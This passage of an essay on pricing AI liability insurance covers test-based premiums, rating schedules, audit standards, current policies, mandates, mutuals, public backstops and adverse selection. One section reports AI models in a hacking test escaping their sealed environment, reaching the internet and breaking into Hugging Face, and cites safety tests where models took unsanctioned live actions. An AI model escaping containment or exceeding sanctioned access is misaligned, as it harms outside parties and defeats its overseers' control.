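Even the measured inputs are less certain than they look, because most tests can't detect a failure rate as low as one in a million. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests to qualify for insurance. If a system passed that many realistic tests without a failure, you could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,900 tasks. An underwriter who used that upper limit as the failure rate would charge Fernhill about $82 million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three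 million tests without a failure. This suggests that tests are much better for pricing frequent, cheap mistakes than rare, expensive ones.

Severity is also difficult to estimate, because the formula requires the average cost of a failure and red teaming finds something close to the worst case. Trout and colleagues would use red teaming to estimate the upper end of the range, which would help an insurer decide how high a limit to offer. For the average, they would rely on incident records and the cost of similar human mistakes, because an employee who gives bad financial advice can cause much the same loss as a chatbot.

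An insurer could also count safeguards twice. If the testers left Fernhill's filters on, the measured failure rate already includes their benefit, and the 0.8 factor lowers the premium for them a second time. Without that factor, the premium would be $200,000.

The formula also leaves out expenses such as the broker's commission and the tests themselves. If these took up another 25% of the premium, the insurer would have to charge about $222,000. The formula is best read as a list of what should affect the price. An underwriter can use it to see where a test result belongs, but it is very little help in sizing the factors that are set by judgment.

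### Turning many findings into one score

Two underwriters could look at the same evidence about Fernhill and choose 0.8 and 1.1. A rating schedule is meant to prevent this by listing the features that matter, giving each a maximum number of points, and tying the total to a discount or surcharge.

The Insurance Services Office, which drafted the AI exclusions, has long assessed communities' fire protection for property insurers. Its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule scores a community from 0 to 105.5 on its emergency communications, its fire department's equipment and training, and its water supply. Insurers charge less where the score is higher. Trout and colleagues want something similar for AI agents, covering guardrails, monitoring, stress tests and governance.

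Suppose guardrails are worth 40 points, test results 30, monitoring 20 and governance 10. Fernhill gets 32, 24, 15 and 7, for a total of 78, and any score between 70 and 84 earns the 0.8 factor. A rival gets full marks for everything except test results, where it gets 5 out of 30, for a total of 75. It receives the same discount as Fernhill despite doing badly on the only part that measures how its agent behaves. A minimum mark for each part would fix this example, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

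Fire insurers have had a long time to get their schedule right, since the current one descends from a schedule published in 1915. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. This finding is a good argument for building codes, but it doesn't show that the scores predict losses.

An AI schedule could still make prices more consistent, and it would show Fernhill which improvements would lower its premium. The discounts could be large. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering reports. They would give more credit for a defence such as CaMeL, which keeps an agent's plan separate from the text it reads, than for a filter that tries to recognise malicious messages. A clever attacker can get past such a filter by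 rewording the attack.

### The four standards as underwriting evidence

An underwriter may not need to do all this work if someone has already audited the applicant. Trout and colleagues compare four standards that an applicant might follow.

| Standard | Publisher | Certificate | Tests | Hallucination | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Yes | Required, with no pass mark | Not mentioned | Probably every five years |
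| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government standards agency | No | Recommended, with no pass mark | Named, with suggested safeguards | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | Required, with no pass mark | Falls under a general check on outputs | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Yes | Required quarterly, with pass marks | Specific safeguards and an outside test | Quarterly |

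(The ISO in the first row is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office.)

An ISO 42001 certificate shows that Fernhill has a process for managing AI. That is useful evidence, but a company can have such a process and still run a bad agent. The NIST framework offers no certificate, so the underwriter would have to check Fernhill's claims about following it. Its main value may come after a loss. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to NIST when deciding whether a company was careful, as they have in cybersecurity. STAR for AI gives detailed evidence about security across the AI supply chain, but much less about whether an agent invents fares.

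AIUC-1 comes closest to what the premium formula needs, because a company has to reach set scores to pass. ElevenLabs counts 51 requirements in it, which auditors adapt to what each agent can do. The standard's controls don't cover the cloud and model providers that an agent depends on, and Trout and colleagues concede that it is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". Quarterly revision keeps the tests current, but a pass in January may not mean the same as a pass in October, which will make it harder to compare scores with claims.

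AIUC's employees also wrote a comparison in which their own standard does well. They tried to limit the bias by using only published texts and applying the same criteria to all four standards. The facts in the table are easy to check, but the criteria favour AIUC-1 because they include specific tests and frequent updates, which it was designed to offer. A comparison that began with supply-chain security would probably have favoured STAR.

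The quality of the auditors also matters. By some estimates, the UK alone has more than 500 firms offering AI assurance, and Trout and colleagues say that few if any hold national accreditation. They argue that insurers will demand good audits because insurers pay when an audit misses something. That works if the company issuing the certificate shares in the losses, but a certifier that earns only fees has a reason to pass its customers. CSIS proposes that governments license independent verifiers, which would help even if insurers were lax.

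Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became an informal condition of insurance. The precedent is encouraging, but AI systems, unlike most electrical appliances, can change substantially within months of passing a test.

### What insurers sell now

Armilla sells the product closest to the one Trout and colleagues describe. Its underwriters price each system from a technical review, according to Armilla AI's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. The policy covers other people's financial losses from wrong outputs and AI agents' mistakes, along with defamation, leaks of private data, property damage and some regulatory costs. In one of its examples, which closely resembles Fernhill's case, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, customers sue, and the insurer pays the settlement and agreed legal costs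 above the deductible.

In January Armilla AI (2026) raised its maximum coverage to $25 million per organisation and said that every policy includes an independent certification of the system. The maximum for any one model is $5 million, so a company would need at least five insured models to reach the full $25 million. Fernhill, which has one agent, would presumably get at most $5 million.

The policy can also name a "Model Metric", an accuracy level the system should reach. In another of Armilla's examples, a purchasing agent falls below its promised accuracy and places orders with the wrong suppliers, and the policy covers the clients' claims. According to Carrier Management, a report by Armilla and the broker Lockton describes setting terms for each model by its industry, use, underlying foundation model and version. This is much more precise than using a revenue band, but the price may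 no longer fit the risk if the version changes without the insurer knowing.

Armilla also sells a warranty that, according to Armilla AI's *AI Insurance*, pays when a vendor's product misses agreed measures of accuracy or bias. An early version was tied closely to Armilla's own test of the model. Armilla AI's *AI Warranty Term Sheet* (2024) capped recovery at the model's annual cost and excluded cases where the buyer used the model with data that was incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla had assessed. This exclusion protected Armilla when its test no longer applied, but it left the buyer without cover when a model is likely to go wrong. The 2026 liability policy is broader and lists drift among the causes of loss it covers.

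Munich Re has sold AI performance insurance since 2018, now under the name aiSure. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer reviews how the customer built the model, then estimates future failures from the model's past performance. The model's quality and stability determine the premium. The policy can cover a company's own losses as well as claims against it, and can pay even when no one is legally liable.

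Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, sells a version of aiSure to AI vendors. The policy sets a target, such as catching 98% of fraudulent transactions. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Mosaic compares a model's past predictions with the actual outcomes before it offers cover. Suppose a bank has 10,000 attempted frauds of $500 each. The vendor promises to catch 98%, which allows 200 misses, but its model catches only 96% and misses 400. If the policy covers losses from the 200 extra misses, the payout is $100,000.

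The limit is 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Cyber and technology E&O policies still cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

This approach makes sense for fraud detection, because the bank eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent and can count the misses. It is harder to apply to Fernhill, whose agent handles requests with no single right answer. Munich Re says it can insure any type of model, including generative AI, but its *aiSure™* describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-cost errors, which tests can measure well.

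Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on standalone AI policies at about $50 million and say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. They think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. That seems optimistic, since a higher limit exposes the insurer to more of the rare, expensive failures that tests measure worst.

### The cost of testing a small buyer

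Careful testing could easily cost more than a small company's premium. A $20,000 test would add an eighth to a $160,000 premium, but it would exceed the entire $15,000 premium Fernhill would pay if priced on revenue. Trout and colleagues accept that the underwriting they describe is too laborious for many customers.

Cyber insurers can already scan a small applicant's defences from outside in minutes. Trout and colleagues propose automating AI underwriting in the same way, and they expect it to use automated tests, AI agents that help the underwriter, and usage data from model and cloud providers. Large or unusual customers would still get a full review.

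An outside scan could cheaply test Fernhill's agent in thousands of conversations. It wouldn't show whether staff approve large refunds or which databases the agent can change, so the insurer would still need information from Fernhill or its suppliers. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents from the inside, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

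Insurers could also test a product once and use the result for every company that buys it. The fire schedule is affordable partly because one score applies to every building in a town. If 200 small shops use Fernhill's agent, a $20,000 test costs $100 per shop. A shop's settings could still invalidate the result, for example by raising the refund limit, so the insurer would also need to check them briefly.

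The small-business product now on sale is much simpler. HSB, part of Munich Re's group, covers injuries, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by a business's use of AI. The product is meant to replace some of the cover that the new general liability exclusions remove. HSB's examples include a cleaning robot that hits a customer and a faulty system that sets off a sprinkler. Other insurers add the cover to their own business policies, according to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*. Jones reports in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* that these insurers can underwrite limits up to $100,000 themselves.

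HSB doesn't advertise any test of the buyer's AI system. That is probably the right choice for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, because a detailed test would cost far more than it could save. But the cover would do little for Fernhill, because its most likely claim is for misquoted fares, a purely financial loss.

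## The case for rough prices through mandates, mutuals and public backstops

Fernhill's model provider is a very different customer from Fernhill or a shop with a chatbot. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, so an insurer can't put them in a large class and average their claims. Suppose five such developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The insurer would have about a 60% chance of seeing no disaster in ten years. After ten disaster-free years, it still wouldn't know whether 1% was right or which developer was the most dangerous.

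Some researchers think these companies should pay a rough price anyway, through compulsory insurance, a mutual or a public scheme.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document in which a US company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also said that its insurance might not fully cover the harm from an AI incident, and that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophe (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers might also lack the expertise.

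Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so these warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports more informative details. Insurance did not pay all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, its D&O insurance is getting more expensive, and it has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

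Anthropic can afford many ordinary losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, enough to pay that settlement 87 times, though it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. It needs insurance mostly for extreme losses, which insurers are least willing to cover.

### A loss that came from testing

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an intruder had stolen credentials and spent most of four days inside its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. CSIS explains that OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with the models' safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information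 about the test.

The models accessed no customer data. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI at the time, asked for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS published its paper in September. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

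An insurer that priced OpenAI by its revenue would have missed this risk, because the models weren't serving a customer when they escaped. It would have needed to know how many such tests OpenAI runs and what separates the models from the internet. LawAI (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among those that disclosed similar failures. The institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs (8%). An insurer can infer little about claims from that rate, because none of the summer's escapes did substantial harm and nobody outside the developers knows how many comparable tests they run.

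### How a rough price could still reduce harm

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks insurance can do the most good when an accident hurts strangers, as this one did. Unlike dissatisfied customers, strangers can't take their business elsewhere. Trout's employer could gain from compulsory cover, although it did not fund the paper.

The argument depends on distinguishing how carefully a company acts from how much it does. A driver's care is how attentively they drive each mile, and their activity is how many miles they drive. An insurer that can't tell careful drivers from careless ones can still charge by the mile, which would lead everyone to drive a bit less.

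Two hypothetical developers are each deciding whether to let AI agents run part of a power grid. Each would earn $50 million a year from the project. The careful developer's agents would do $20 million of harm to other people in an average year, and the careless developer's would do $100 million. If neither developer expects to pay for that harm, both go ahead.

Suppose an insurer can't tell the two developers apart and charges each $60 million. Both projects become unprofitable, so neither goes ahead. The premium has stopped a project that would have done $50 million more harm than good, but also one that would have done $30 million more good than harm. The result is better overall but unfair to the careful developer. The premium also gives neither developer a reason to be more careful, because better safeguards wouldn't lower it.

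Trout gives several reasons why developers might ignore harm. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs it nothing. It might also expect the government to rescue it, its founders might be overconfident, and it might fear losing the market to rivals if it slows down. A premium makes the developer pay for some of the possible harm now, even if its managers think the harm will never happen.

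This partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff, who mainly doubt that insurers can reward care. Trout also points out that insurers can require a precaution without pricing it, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance, an insurer might require a developer to physically disconnect its hacking tests from the internet.

The weak point is that premiums would be too small to make the major developers scale back their activity much. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is less than 0.2% of the money Anthropic has on hand. Trout says the major developers could afford such premiums, which helps the case for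 a mandate.

A flat yearly fee is especially weak, because a firm could run ten times as many risky tests without paying more. Trout's argument works only if the premium rises with something like the number of agents in use or the computing power used for hazardous tests. Trout says the required cover could scale with activity, but doesn't propose a measure of activity.

### Two ways to write a mandate

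Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Losses | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, such as infrastructure failures or biological and chemical harm |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
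| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no such subsidiaries |

Under the broad law, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers with low prices, exclude the worst risks, and learn from claims what they should have charged. They would have little reason to study each buyer, because the cover would be spread over so many small policies. The largest developers would probably insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives, which it describes as balance-sheet partitions. If Anthropic put $2 billion into a captive, it would be moving money between its own accounts, and nobody with different interests would be checking its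 safeguards.

The narrow law concentrates money and attention on a few developers. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on one developer has a strong reason to study the risk before a claim arrives. That seems to me a good argument for keeping the law narrow, but a company with Anthropic's resources could pay $2 billion without insurance. The law would therefore help mainly by having an outsider inspect the developer, and much less by providing extra money for victims.

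The required coverage might also be impossible to buy. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million, and the law would then stop frontier development unless someone created a new insurer. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government would make the insurance industry set up a joint underwriting association, a pool through which many insurers share a risk that none of them wants. Trout expects this pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses.

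### When the rough price is badly wrong

A rough price is useful only if its error is modest. The power-grid example worked because $60 million was a reasonable average. At $2 million, both developers would have gone ahead, and they might have felt safer for being insured. A price of $3 billion would have stopped almost any project, however careful the developer.

Trout finds that insurers have priced other catastrophes fairly well when they knew the risk existed, even if they had little data on it. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with Covid-19, but insurers that covered businesses' lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

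Pricing was worse for terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies for no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices enormously. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The price had been zero for years, so it could not have discouraged risk-taking, and it then jumped just when buyers most needed cover.

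AI poses both kinds of risk. Insurers already know that a model might help someone make a weapon, so they can at least debate how likely that is. But probably few were charging for the chance that a model would hack another company during a test. Trout proposes making insurers look for new threats regularly.

AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how the US Treasury already publishes a detailed imaginary terrorist attack each year, which might involve data centres, and asks insurers to estimate their losses. A similar exercise for AI would be cheap. It would help insurers estimate how much a disaster would cost, but not how often to expect one.

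### The nuclear record

Nuclear insurers did better at covering a rare kind of disaster. They were reluctant to insure reactors at first, which made US utilities hesitate to build them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required cover and promised government help with losses above it, and insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the first layer of cover.

A 1981 study inferred from the pool's premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident, meaning damage to a reactor's core, in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was one in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implied an accident every four years, and the government's figure implied one every 200. A 1992 study compared both figures with what had happened at real plants and found the insurers'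 more accurate.

This is impressive, but the premiums may have reflected an accident that the government's experts hadn't seen. The government's estimate dates from 1975, and the 1981 study came two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Premiums also contain a loading, which could make the insurers look more pessimistic than they were. Roughly 100 US reactors have run for more than 40 years since then. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten more accidents, but there have been none. The insurers may have been right about the plants of the 1970s, but their figure would have been far too high for later ones.

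The pool's profits also do not prove that its prices were accurate, because it has a monopoly on the cover it sells and could overcharge for decades without losing customers.

The pool also varies its premiums by plant. Its engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge. Trout notes that these ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports and with the industry's private safety index, which suggests the engineers notice the same problems as other inspectors. But there have been too few accidents to show whether price differences of up to 40% were the right size.

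CSIS thinks the comparison with AI fails because reactors are few, stay in known places and answer to one regulator, and an accident happens at a single site, whereas one AI model runs inside thousands of unrelated businesses. The comparison works better for AI developers, because there are even fewer developers than reactors. But an inspection of an AI laboratory would go out of date much faster than an inspection of a reactor.

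Insurers were also covering only part of the nuclear risk. The pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has barely grown since 1957.

### A mutual owned by rivals

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies insure one another through a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes an early model, the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment.

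The mutual's members would be the few frontier developers. Under Trout's mandate they would have to buy cover from someone, and a mutual would probably be cheapest because it returns any surplus to them. Without a mandate, the most reckless developer could stay out. For example, Lawfare reports that every major laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, but that membership is voluntary and the Forum has no legal authority or government oversight.

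In a mutual, peer review would replace the rating table that insurers use for ordinary businesses. Five developers are too few to produce such a table, but they employ people who understand how a model might escape from a test. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, engineers from the other members could determine what went wrong and tell the mutual what the developer must fix before renewal. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as companies in the nuclear industry have done.

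To do this well, the reviewers would need to see the agents' logs, the test design, a list of the safeguards that were off, and a record of when staff noticed the escape. A developer won't want to give these to its competitors, since they could reveal an unreleased model's abilities or help someone suing the company. Removing names would hardly disguise one of five AI companies, though it helps when thousands of pilots report near misses. The mutual could instead employ its own staff to read the logs and pass on only the lessons. It could also refuse to insure a member that withheld them, though that threat is weak unless the law requires insurance.

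Members would have a strong reason to watch one another because they would share the losses. Suppose the mutual has $500 million and one of its five members causes a $2 billion loss. Split equally, the remaining $1.5 billion comes to $300 million per member, so the other four pay a total of $1.2 billion for a loss their rival caused.

That is a large subsidy from careful companies to a careless one. The careless company also pays only a fifth of the shortfall, which gives it less reason to prevent the loss than it would have on its own. The mutual could reduce both problems by making each member pay the first $500 million of any loss it causes.

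There is some evidence that mutuals can manage this. Trout finds that nearly all of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that many of the largest US law firms formed mutuals despite competing with one another, and predicts that AI companies would do the same if they were liable for one another's disasters. But lawyers' mistakes are a familiar kind of loss, and the law firms had many past examples to learn from.

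Collusion worries me more than the subsidy. Five companies that set safety standards together could write them to keep out a sixth, or quietly agree not to adopt an expensive precaution. Negligence law might encourage this, because courts usually decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout acknowledges that a monopoly insurer could then save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, would remove that incentive.

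Antitrust law already limits what rivals can agree on. According to ProMarket, companies can ask the US Justice Department to review a joint project in advance, and a favourable letter makes a later case much less likely, though still possible. A letter could permit the developers to share safety findings but forbid them to discuss prices or release dates. Letting an outsider attend the reviews would also help, perhaps one of the evaluators now working inside some laboratories.

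### Incident data, licensed verifiers and a public backstop

In a paper for CSIS, Gregory Allen proposes a bigger role for the government but would leave most of the insuring to private companies. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the research.

Allen would start with the incident database. One part would collect voluntary, anonymous reports. It would be modelled on the aviation system that NASA has run since 1976, which gives people who report near misses some protection from punishment. For the other part, companies would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

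CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than security flaws, because knowing that a chatbot invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. That is true of many incidents but not of the Hugging Face intrusion, since a full report would have described a flaw that let the models out. The database's operators would need to hold some reports back until developers had fixed the flaws they described.

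The verifiers would be private organisations with a government licence to check AI systems against published standards. Connecticut will license up to five in a pilot that starts in July 2027. The scheme is voluntary, but courts will give some weight to a successful check. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

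The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, as banks chose the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a licence and that their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they check. These rules don't fully answer Weil, because a verifier would still want the developer to hire it again. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil prefers compulsory liability insurance, because insurers have their own money at stake. The two ideas work well together if the insurer, rather than the developer, picks the verifier.

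The last part of Allen's plan is a backstop for losses too large for private insurers. Its layers are modeled on nuclear insurance, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives rough figures for them: about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, then the government. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposed a similar three-part scheme a year earlier.

Suppose a model failure costs $40 billion. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, an industry fund pays the next $20 billion by collecting $4 billion from each of five developers after the event, and the public pays the remaining $19.5 billion. The developers have a strong reason to prevent the first $20.5 billion of damage. Unless the government charges them for covering the rest, they have no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $21 billion or $40 billion.

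A free guarantee is valuable to a developer even in years when nothing happens, because it could let the developer borrow more cheaply or take on riskier work than its investors would otherwise accept. So I think CSIS is wrong to say the backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out. Developers may already expect a rescue, though, and charging them for a written backstop could be better than leaving them with a free, unwritten promise. Trout suggests that a well-designed backstop could work like a tax on the risk.

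Allen proposes that Congress prepare the backstop now but delay it until the database shows how large the losses might be. The law would also have to define which failures the backstop covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years fighting over $1.4 billion because they disagreed about whether the attack was an act of war. A dispute over whether one model caused thousands of separate losses could easily be harder to resolve.

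Private investors could take on some of the government's share of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for earthquakes and hurricanes, where a measured magnitude or wind speed can determine whether investors lose their money. Nobody has an equally simple measurement for an AI disaster.

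## What goes wrong when different AI risks share a rating class

Mandates and mutuals are meant for the few companies that train frontier models. Fernhill and the many firms like it will mostly buy ordinary cover, which most insurers still price by class. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article in Insurance Thought Leadership by Joerg Proeve, a consultant and former chief operating officer of a cyber MGA, describes the usual method. A technology company buys a standard E&O policy with an AI endorsement, and the insurer sets the premium from revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, as it would for a payroll software company.

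### Two firms that look the same

Suppose Fernhill has a rival called Marlow, also invented.

| | Fernhill | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 million | $10 million |
| Employees | 60 | 60 |
| Sector | Customer-service software | Customer-service software |
| Claims in the last three years | None | None |
| Refunds the agent can issue alone | Up to $200 | Any amount |
| What the agent can change | Bookings | Bookings and customer records |
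| Hourly cap on refunds | $5,000 | None |

An underwriter who sees only the first four rows would charge both firms $15,000. Suppose a fault makes each firm's agent pay refunds that customers aren't owed, and no one notices for the 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. Fernhill's cap limits its loss to $300,000. If Marlow's agent pays out $30,000 an hour, Marlow loses $1.8 million.

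Past claims do little to separate safer firms from riskier ones. A firm with a 2% chance of a claim each year has a 94% chance of going three years without one, and a firm five times as risky still has a 73% chance. Headcount can even mislead the underwriter, because a firm that dismisses the staff who approve refunds looks smaller while its agent becomes more dangerous.

Insurers could ask for more, but Proeve says they have a reason not to look too closely. An insurer that finds a weakness in a client's system and does nothing about it could face a claim itself. Policyholders worry that an insurer would use their internal data against them in a dispute over cover.

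### How a shared price drives out the safer firms

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to explain why this matters. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will offer only an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale drops and the price falls further. According to *Adverse Selection* (Hendren, 2020), Akerlof thought a similar process explained why people over 65 could not buy health insurance.

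Suppose an insurer covers 100 safer AI firms, each with an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and 100 riskier ones, each with an expected loss of $100,000. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge each firm $60,000 a year to break even, before its own costs and profit. The safer firms will pay more than their expected loss to avoid risk, but if $40,000 is the most they will pay, they all drop their coverage.

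The insurer now collects $6 million from the risky firms and expects to pay them $10 million, so it has to raise the price to $100,000. The safer firms have no insurance, although each would have paid twice what its cover costs to provide. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists this among the ways that cover for AI agents could fail, and adds that high-risk users would buy high limits. Nobody has published the claims data that would show whether this is already happening.

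### Letting buyers sort themselves

In Akerlof's model, insurers can compete only on price. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) lets them compete on contract terms too, which gives buyers a way to reveal their own risk. The usual tool is the deductible, the part of each loss the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything.

Suppose every incident costs $400,000, and a safer firm has a 5% chance of one each year while a risky firm has a 25% chance. Firms count each dollar of expected uninsured loss as two dollars, so a safer firm would pay up to $40,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. The insurer offers full cover for $100,000, or cover with a $200,000 deductible for $10,000. The table adds the premium to twice each firm's expected uninsured loss.

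| | Full cover | $200,000 deductible | No cover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safer firm | $100,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Risky firm | $100,000 | $110,000 | $200,000 |

Safer firms choose the deductible and risky firms choose full cover. The insurer breaks even on both without testing anyone. But the safer firms have to carry half of every loss themselves to show that they are safe.

The menu fails if a risky firm thinks it is safe. That firm would choose the deductible plan and pay a $10,000 premium, while the insurer should expect to pay it $50,000 in claims. If every risky firm made this mistake, the insurer would have to charge $30,000 for the deductible plan. The premium and the uninsured risk would together cost a safer firm $50,000, so it would do better without insurance.

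AI firms could easily make this mistake. Fernhill would need millions of test conversations to learn how often its agent causes an expensive failure, and a month without complaints is weak evidence that such failures are rare.

But firms' ignorance of their own risk can also prevent adverse selection, which requires buyers to know more than the insurer. If none of the 200 firms knew which kind it was, each would expect to lose $60,000 and would be willing to pay the shared price. Trout points to research in which overconfident people buy less insurance and cautious people buy more, which can leave insurers with lower-risk customers than average. Economists call this advantageous selection. It could undermine one of the standard arguments for compulsory insurance, but Trout says it is unclear whether firms behave this way.

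The most plausible case is in between. Marlow knows that it has no cap on refunds, but it doesn't know how often its agent will go wrong. It therefore knows enough to find a shared price attractive, but probably too little for the insurer to learn much from its choice of deductible.

Another weakness of the theory, according to Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017), is that Rothschild and Stiglitz's model often has no equilibrium, meaning no stable set of contracts. If only one firm in 20 were risky, a rival could offer everyone full cover for $24,000, which the safer firms would prefer to the deductible. Another insurer could then attract only the safer firms by offering a policy with a $20,000 deductible for $21,000, leaving the first rival with the risky ones.

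The model also assumes that buyers differ only in how dangerous their systems are. Real firms differ in how much cash they hold too, and a firm with plenty of money might choose a large deductible simply because it can afford one.

### How accurate the sorting has to be

If buyers won't sort themselves reliably, the insurer has to do it. Go back to full cover for the 200 firms, and suppose an underwriter puts a share *a* of each kind into the correct class. The class labelled "low" then contains 100*a* safer firms and 100(1 − *a*) risky ones, so its break-even price is:

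**20,000*a* + 100,000(1 − *a*) = 100,000 − 80,000*a***

Safer firms will pay that price only if it is $40,000 or less, which requires *a* to be at least 75%.

| Accuracy | Price of the "low" class | Safer firms that buy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (a coin toss) | $60,000 | 0 |
| 74% | $40,800 | 0 |
| 75% | $40,000 | 75 |
| 90% | $28,000 | 90 |
| 100% | $20,000 | 100 |

Raising the figure from 50% to 74% doesn't keep any of the safer firms in the market, but raising it one more percentage point keeps 75 of them. Real buyers would differ in what they are willing to pay, so the change would be more gradual. But an insurer could still spend a lot on slightly better questions and see almost no improvement in who buys.

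Even at 90% accuracy, the underwriter puts ten safer firms in the "high" class. They won't pay that class's price, so they go without cover, though they are as safe as the 90 firms that bought it in the "low" class. They could ask for a closer look, but a technical test costs $20,000, and cover at the "low" price of $28,000 is worth only $12,000 more to them than it costs. Each of the ten risky firms in the "low" class pays $72,000 less than its expected loss, and the 90 safer firms there make up the difference, each paying $8,000 more than its own expected loss.

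That discount also gives the other 90 risky firms a reason to look safe. The "low" class can hold one risky firm for every three safer ones before its price passes $40,000. It starts with ten risky firms, so it can take 20 more. If 21 of the remaining 90 learn to give the answers that earn a "low" rating, the safer firms leave and the classifier has failed, even though it still identifies safer firms as accurately as before.

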